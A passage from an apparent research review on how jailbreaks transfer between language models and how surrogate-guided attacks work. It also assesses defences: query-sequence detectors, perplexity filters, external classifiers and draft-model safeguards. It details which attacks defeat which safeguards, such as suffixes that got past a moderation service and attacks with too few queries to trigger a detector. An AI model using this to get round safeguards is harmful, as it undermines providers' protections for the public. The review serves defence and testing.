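The limited evidence on optimised suffixes and recent commercial models suggests that they transfer poorly. In the Inpainting study, GCG suffixes from a local model succeeded on only 4% of requests to GPT-5. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, thinks such suffixes still work but that transfer from white-box searches has weakened because companies' training methods have diverged. This is according to the notes to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, his interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The notes cite no measurements, so this is an informed opinion, and stronger safeguards could produce the same decline.

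*Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, CyberScoop's summary of a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, contains a claim more favorable to attackers. It mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but names no study. The most likely source is the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which Fredrikson co-wrote. If so, the frontier systems were GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

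In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms while working on small open models, and the best algorithm then succeeded every time on a much larger, hardened model. The algorithm made new prompts using the larger model's own weights, so this result is not new evidence of prompt transfer.

In the clearest recent case of a finished prompt carrying over between models, a jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official interface. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but the jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media, succeeded every time.

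Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the safeguards had left a publicly known weakness in place. However, two other attacks, one taking 45 minutes of work and the other two and a half hours, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. If nearly any competent jailbreak worked on V4-Pro, the success of an old one is weak evidence that the model inherited a particular flaw, or that an older version is a good place to test attacks on its successor. Nobody in this case used a surrogate to optimise or rank attacks.

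For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI combined known jailbreak techniques into about 1,500 attacks and ran the same set against four commercial systems. An attack counted as *universal* if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyber attacks or chemical weapons.

| System | Universal jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one |
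|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Found | $24 in the weakest field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in total against the two weaker systems, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four systems faced the same attacks, which also tested for shared weaknesses. None of these jailbreaks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some may still have worked on a smaller share of requests, since an attack that succeeded on 70% of them would not have counted as universal.

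The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including surrogate-guided attacks. FAR.AI presents the results as a minimum standard and does not certify the two stronger systems as secure. The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the systems than for predicting what another attacker would spend.

The most recent commercial models for which there is evidence about surrogate guidance are older than the systems on FAR.AI's list. TriageFuzz's high success rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't show that it would work as well on those newer systems, which have had further safety training and additional safeguards.

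### Why rates from different studies disagree

**Judges.** The definition of success has changed along with the models. Meade and colleagues criticise earlier work for judging answers by searching for stock refusal phrases, and used Llama-Guard, a classifier for harmful content, instead. They limited each answer to 64 tokens, so the classifier could assess only the beginning. An answer that began agreeably but then became useless could count as a success, and the classifier could miss one that became harmful later.

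Scoring a response by its opening words has become even less reliable because OpenAI now trains models to answer some harmful requests with safe information instead of a refusal. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, a judge that looks only for an agreeable opening would count such an answer as a jailbreak. FAR.AI checks whether the answer complies, whether it serves the attacker's purpose, and whether it covers specific points a useful answer would contain.

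Zou and colleagues set GPT and Claude to give their most likely answer and took one answer per prompt. For PaLM 2, they left random sampling on, took eight answers per prompt, and counted a success if any of them complied. The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix scored 36.1% on PaLM 2 this way. If all requests were equally hard, that would mean a rate of 5.4% per answer. Because requests differ in difficulty, the true rate per answer is higher, but how much higher is unknown. PaLM 2's 36.1% is therefore not comparable with Claude 1's 37.6%.

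Luck also affects attacks that write a new prompt each time. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 requests and measured how much the results varied. With yes-or-no results, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the prompts succeed and 0.3 when one in ten or nine in ten do. The standard deviation averaged 0.31 for PAIR and 0.44 for ReNeLLM, so testing either attack with one prompt per request can easily give a misleading result. A standard deviation of zero can mean that all ten prompts failed or that all ten succeeded.

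A commercial model usually receives a hidden system prompt before the user's text, and researchers seldom know what it says. Xu and colleagues found that adding a short safety reminder to the system prompt cut PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 37% to about 8%, but on Mistral-7B only from 79.5% to about 67.5%. If one provider uses a reminder like this and another doesn't, an outsider could mistake its effect for a difference between the models themselves, or in how closely each resembles the surrogate.

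Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working. When Meade and colleagues tested GPT-4 the following year, they found little transfer. OpenAI may have changed the model or added a filter by then without announcing it. The two studies also used different requests and judges, and the 46.9% figure comes from a test that allowed the attacker four suffixes per request. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

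One update to the target model can reduce a finished suffix's success rate to zero. An update may also make a surrogate-guided search take longer or fail, but the search doesn't depend on an old suffix still working.

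## Defences and safety testing

A surrogate-guided attack needs a score from the target, enough queries to make use of it, a surrogate whose rankings carry over to the target, and a harmful answer that reaches the attacker. A provider can try to remove any of these. Many developers instead train the model to refuse more reliably, one of the most common defences in Xu and colleagues' survey. This training adds little computation per query, but developers have to repeat it for every model, and earlier attacks have jailbroken many models trained this way.

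### Making the score go out of date

Providers have made scores harder to get by restricting logprobs. They can also make scores unreliable by changing the system during an attack. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents such a defence against attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt.

One defence uses a small language model to rewrite every prompt before the target receives it. The rewriter learns in advance to turn jailbreaks back into the plain requests they disguise, which the target is more likely to refuse. It also learns to reword harmless prompts so that they get good answers. Once in use, the system treats any prompt that the target refuses as harmful, and trains the rewriter to make that refusal firmer. An attacker who sends many versions of a refused prompt therefore strengthens the defence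 against later versions.

A long run of near-identical prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To limit this, the system splits each update into a part that repeats recent updates and a part that is new, and shrinks the repeated part to 1% of its size. If recent updates all lay along the first axis and the next one is (3, 4), the system applies (0.03, 4).

AutoDAN's success rate on GPT-4o mini, as judged by Llama Guard, was 67% with no defence, 40% with the rewriter alone and 23% when the rewriter also learned during the attack. Most of the protection therefore came from rewriting prompts. Kaneko and colleagues did not test PAL or GCQ. Their system could reinforce its own mistakes, because a harmless question that the target wrongly refuses counts as harmful in later training. They report that answers to harmless prompts improved overall, which suggests this was not a serious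 problem in their tests.

### Detecting a search across queries

PAL and GCQ send thousands of queries in a row that differ from each other by only a token or two. A single query doesn't show this pattern and may just look like an odd prompt. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this kind of pattern to detect attacks on image classifiers.

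One detector stores each account's recent image queries. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and computes its average distance from them. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account, and the provider can close it. The detector's designers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order.

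Chen, Carlini and Wagner measured success by the number of detections before an attack worked, since the attacker would lose an account with each detection. One standard attack took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. Another took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both rates are about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible for a detector that compares each query with 50 earlier ones and clears its history after every detection. When the researchers modified the slower attack to disguise its queries, it still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

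A good surrogate leaves such a detector fewer queries to analyse. PAL's successful attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 averaged 1,700 queries, which would trigger about 33 detections at the same rate. MAJIC averaged 13 queries against GPT-4o, too few to trigger a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a pure transfer attack leaves no sequence to detect, because it sends the target no queries during its search.

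A provider could act after fewer similar queries to catch more attacks, but it would then flag more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) studies this trade-off. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, an ordinary account that sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept that a real service might need a lower rate.

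The problem is probably worse for text, because people often resend a question with small edits, and a company may send thousands of requests built from one template. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) similarly objects to detectors that compare queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly alike.

Newer systems for language models therefore look at more than similarity. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) introduces AdvGuard, which looks for attempts to extract a service's hidden instructions. It links the queries in a session into a graph. While a group of linked queries is small, AdvGuard relies on a risk score for each prompt. Once the group is large enough, it also checks the group's structure for anomalies, and a neural network classifies the suspicious groups. If the network identifies an attack, AdvGuard refuses further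 queries from that session. Because it scores individual prompts from the start, AdvGuard has some chance of stopping a short attack that a detector relying only on query sequences would miss.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) deals with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. One of its defences keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history and judges them together. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 queries, it detected harmful users better than checks on single prompts did. PAL should be easier to catch this way than a divided task, because every PAL query contains the same harmful request. This is an inference, since the benchmark doesn't cover optimised suffixes.

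The same defence assumes that the provider can tell which queries come from the same user. *TwinGate* (2026) presents a detector that also targets harmful tasks split across queries, but is designed for traffic the provider cannot trace to individual users. The paper reports that its detector performed better than three other defences, judged by how many harmful tasks each recognised and how many harmless requests each wrongly flagged.

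### Filtering improbable text

Optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, and a language model can measure this. *Perplexity* is a standard measure of how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 30 means the text is about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens at every step. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 30, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. Because the two parts are equally long, the perplexity of the whole prompt is their geometric mean, about 548. A filter with a threshold of 175.6, which several studies have used, would accept the request alone but block it with the suffix.

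Hayase and colleagues expect a filter like this to catch GCQ in its published form, because its prompts contain so many seemingly random tokens. It should catch PAL's suffixes for the same reason. But the filter measures how unusual a text is rather than how harmful it is, so it has little basis for flagging jailbreaks that read like ordinary language, as most prompts from MAJIC, TAP and Inpainting do.

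The perplexity filter also blocks a good deal of harmless text. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested the filter and Llama Guard 2 on ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts. The filter accepted 88% of them, while Llama Guard 2 accepted 98%. Wrongly blocked prompts probably include code, tables and misspelled questions, though the researchers do not break down the errors.

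### Making surrogates less useful

A developer could also try to make its model so unlike the available surrogates that jailbreaks no longer transfer. Hayase and colleagues argue that a defence relying only on this will fail, because an attacker who can query the target can succeed even when finished prompts don't transfer. In their tests with two Vicuna models, GCQ often succeeded and pure transfer never did, which supports the argument.

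In earlier work on image classifiers, Chen, Carlini and Wagner noted that training a classifier on adversarial images made with several other models, one of the best-known defences against transferred images, does not stop attacks that query the target. They proposed combining this training with their detector, so that each would cover the attacks the other misses.

Preventing jailbreaks from transferring from a surrogate to the target is worthwhile because it stops attackers who never query the target. To stop surrogate-guided attacks too, a defence would have to make the surrogate's rankings of candidate prompts no better than chance at predicting which ones work on the target. A low transfer rate is no evidence that a defence has done this.

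Limiting distillation is another way to keep surrogates from resembling the target. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off* describes detectors for attempts to copy a model. They suit methods like the one Papernot and colleagues used on digit classifiers, where the attacker makes each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, but are less suited to the distillation that Angell and colleagues tested, which used varied, harmless instructions.

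A cap on queries would have to be very low to stop attackers from distilling a surrogate from the target model's answers. Mu and colleagues improved their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 1,000 answers, and many ordinary business customers would need more than that. The surrogate in the GCQ attack did not need distillation.

Angell and colleagues conclude from their distillation results that safeguards trained into a model's weights remain exposed however much the developer strengthens them, because harmless answers are enough to build a surrogate that yields more transferable jailbreaks. This conclusion may be too strong. Their experiments show that distillation increases transfer between open-weight models, but not that better safety training would fail to reduce it. For example, GPT-4o mini remained hard to jailbreak with GCG even after Mu and colleagues had distilled it.

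### Checking prompts and answers outside the model

Angell and colleagues recommend using separate classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, to check a model's inputs or outputs. The model no longer has to balance helpfulness against refusal within a single set of weights. Recognising a harmful answer may also be easier than never producing one, and a provider can audit, adjust or replace a classifier without retraining the model. Their study did not include an external classifier, so they support this recommendation with argument rather than measurements.

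Llama Guard 2, which Meta released in 2024, can work as a *pre-model guard*, which checks only the prompt, before the target model answers, or as a *post-model guard*, which checks the prompt and answer together. Cai and colleagues found that the pre-model guard caught 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN had generated for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Checking the answer helps when the prompt's purpose is hidden, but the provider must first generate an answer that it may then discard.

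Because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, a classifier that accepts 98% of ordinary prompts can still block many more harmless prompts than jailbreaks. For example, if a million prompts include 1,000 jailbreaks, a classifier that catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else would block 900 jailbreaks and 19,980 harmless prompts. Only about 4% of the blocked prompts would be attacks. A provider could reduce these mistakes by sending flagged prompts to a second, more careful check instead of refusing them outright.

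Attackers can also target the classifier, so moving a safeguard outside the model doesn't make it immune to search. Hayase and colleagues got 87% of harmful strings past the original Llama Guard within 320 queries, using 20-token suffixes. Against OpenAI's moderation service, a single suffix worked on 99.2% of 554 strings that weren't used in the search. This rate somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because the service had let through 34% of all the strings with nothing added.

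The moderation service gave the attacker unusually good conditions because it was free and returned a numerical score for every category of harm, which is the graded signal a search needs. A chat service can keep the scores from its built-in classifier private. The attacker in these tests also wrote the text that the classifier read, whereas a post-model guard reads the target's answer, which an attacker controls only indirectly. A successful prompt then has to get past both the model and the guard. The tests therefore show that classifiers can be fooled, but not how often an attack would defeat a model and a classifier together.

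### Trying a prompt on small models first

Transfer can also help the defender. If jailbreaks written for a large model tend to work on a small one, a provider can run each suspicious prompt on the small model first and check its response. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea, using *draft models* with only 125 or 135 million parameters.

Researchers first checked that jailbreaks transfer from larger models to small ones. They used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to make about 30,000 prompts against three larger models, then tried them on six small ones. GCG prompts worked on both models in a pair up to 88% of the time. AutoDAN prompts peaked at 53%, and most pairs were below 20%. GCG's figure is probably high because jailbreaks transfer more easily from models with substantial safety training to tiny models with little or none.

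The safeguard works in three steps:

1. The draft model writes 20 short-lived answers to the prompt, which no user ever sees.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads each answer together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe, which means at least 4 of the 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the target.

Using several answers should help when a jailbreak works on the draft model only some of the time. Suppose the system blocks a prompt when at least 4 of 20 answers are unsafe, and each answer has a 30% chance of being unsafe if the prompt is a jailbreak and a 1% chance if it is ordinary. If the answers were independent, the system would block 89% of the jailbreaks and only about 4 in 100,000 ordinary prompts. But Cai and colleagues found that the number of answers made little difference at most thresholds. This suggests that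 answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so the extra ones add less information than the calculation assumes.

The table compares the safeguard with Llama Guard 2 alone.

| Safeguard | Ordinary prompts accepted | Time to reject a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 on the prompt | 98% | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2 on the prompt and the target's answer | 98% to 99% | up to 334 seconds |
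| Draft model with Llama Guard 2 | 98% | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds |

With the better draft model, the draft-model safeguard reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with the pre-model guard and 17.4% compared with the post-model guard. The first average combines a 57% reduction for GCG with one of less than 8% for AutoDAN. If these are relative reductions, a miss rate of 28% on AutoDAN's prompts would fall only to about 26%. The averages leave out PAIR, whose readable prompts are closer to what an attacker would use against a current service. Results against the post-model guard varied so much between models and attacks that the draft-model safeguard probably did worse in some cases.

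The false-refusal figure is also less certain than it appears in the table. In an appendix, acceptance of ordinary prompts "reaches 95%" at a threshold of 20%. A higher threshold should block fewer prompts, so this is hard to reconcile with 98% acceptance at a threshold of 15%. The test prompts were everyday tasks, so these figures don't measure how often the safeguard blocks harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as medicine or computer security.

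The delay for ordinary users was small, at 0.59%. The enormous time saving over the post-model guard was partly due to slow hardware. Cai and colleagues ran the large models on a single processor, where one full answer could take minutes. A commercial service would save less time because it generates answers much faster.

It is also unclear how much of the protection depends on transfer. A tiny model with little safety training may give an unsafe answer to a harmful request even without a jailbreak. In that case the draft model helps by exposing a disguised request, but this does not show that it shares the target's weaknesses. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) separates transfer from weak safety training more cleanly. It combines a suspicious template with ten test requests, each about a different kind of harm, that two open models normally refuse. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm,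 it labels the template a jailbreak. The template must have caused the change, because the models refuse the same requests without it. But the test suits templates that work on many requests, and could miss a suffix made for only one.

Cai and colleagues did not test the safeguard against an attacker who knows about the draft model. They argue that such an attack would be difficult because the draft model and the target split text into different tokens. This is a weak reason for confidence, because surrogates were able to guide PAL and GCQ despite different tokenisers.

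### Using the attacks in safety testing

A developer testing its own model has the weights, so it can compute gradients without a surrogate. Surrogate-guided search is still useful for measuring what an outsider could achieve through the deployed service, with its filters and account limits in place. It also lets independent testers work without the weights. Running white-box and surrogate-guided attacks on the same requests would show how much keeping the weights secret protects the model. If the white-box attack succeeded on 90% of requests and the surrogate-guided one on 10%, a leak of the weights would remove most of the protection.

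After fixing a weakness, a developer should rerun the whole search rather than just retry the old prompt, because a similar prompt may still work.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. If an attack fails on all 50 test requests, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still about 5.8%, and that limit applies only to the same attack on similar requests. A tester who had tried only RAL on Llama-2-7B would have badly underestimated the risk, because Andriushchenko and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on that model.

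When an attack fails, testers can rule out some of the possible reasons. Running the same code on an open model that the attack is known to jailbreak would expose a bug or a badly formatted goal string. If the target returns scores, a small probe set would show whether the surrogate was giving any guidance. If it wasn't, the failure is almost no evidence of how the target would hold up against an attack with a good surrogate.

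Readers can interpret a success rate only if the report gives the conditions under which it was measured. The last column shows how much each condition affected the success rate in earlier experiments.

| What to state | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Text, logprobs or other scores; active filters; model version and date | Scoring one candidate took PAL 1 query on some interfaces and up to 36 on others |
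| Query budget | Limit per request; queries spent on training a surrogate; cost of failed attacks | One surrogate took 120,000 queries to train before it saved any |
| Surrogate | Exact model; its safety training; any retraining; results without it | Changing the draft model in probe sampling moved success from 57% to 91% |
| Judge | Definition of success; who or what applied it; answers per prompt | Mu and colleagues got 92% with a classifier and 52% by counting refusal phrases |

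The number of answers per prompt matters because a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply once. Angell and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 and report both the average and the highest score over ten answers. If one answer scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 and the highest is 1. The average estimates the expected score of a single attempt, while the highest is closer to what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

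A success rate also leaves out information a developer needs to fix the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and call for different defences. For example, a suffix that a text filter would catch could have the same 40% success rate as a fictional setting that only a check on the model's answer would catch. Listing which requests each attack succeeded on, and which safeguard stopped the rest, would help the developer decide what to change.
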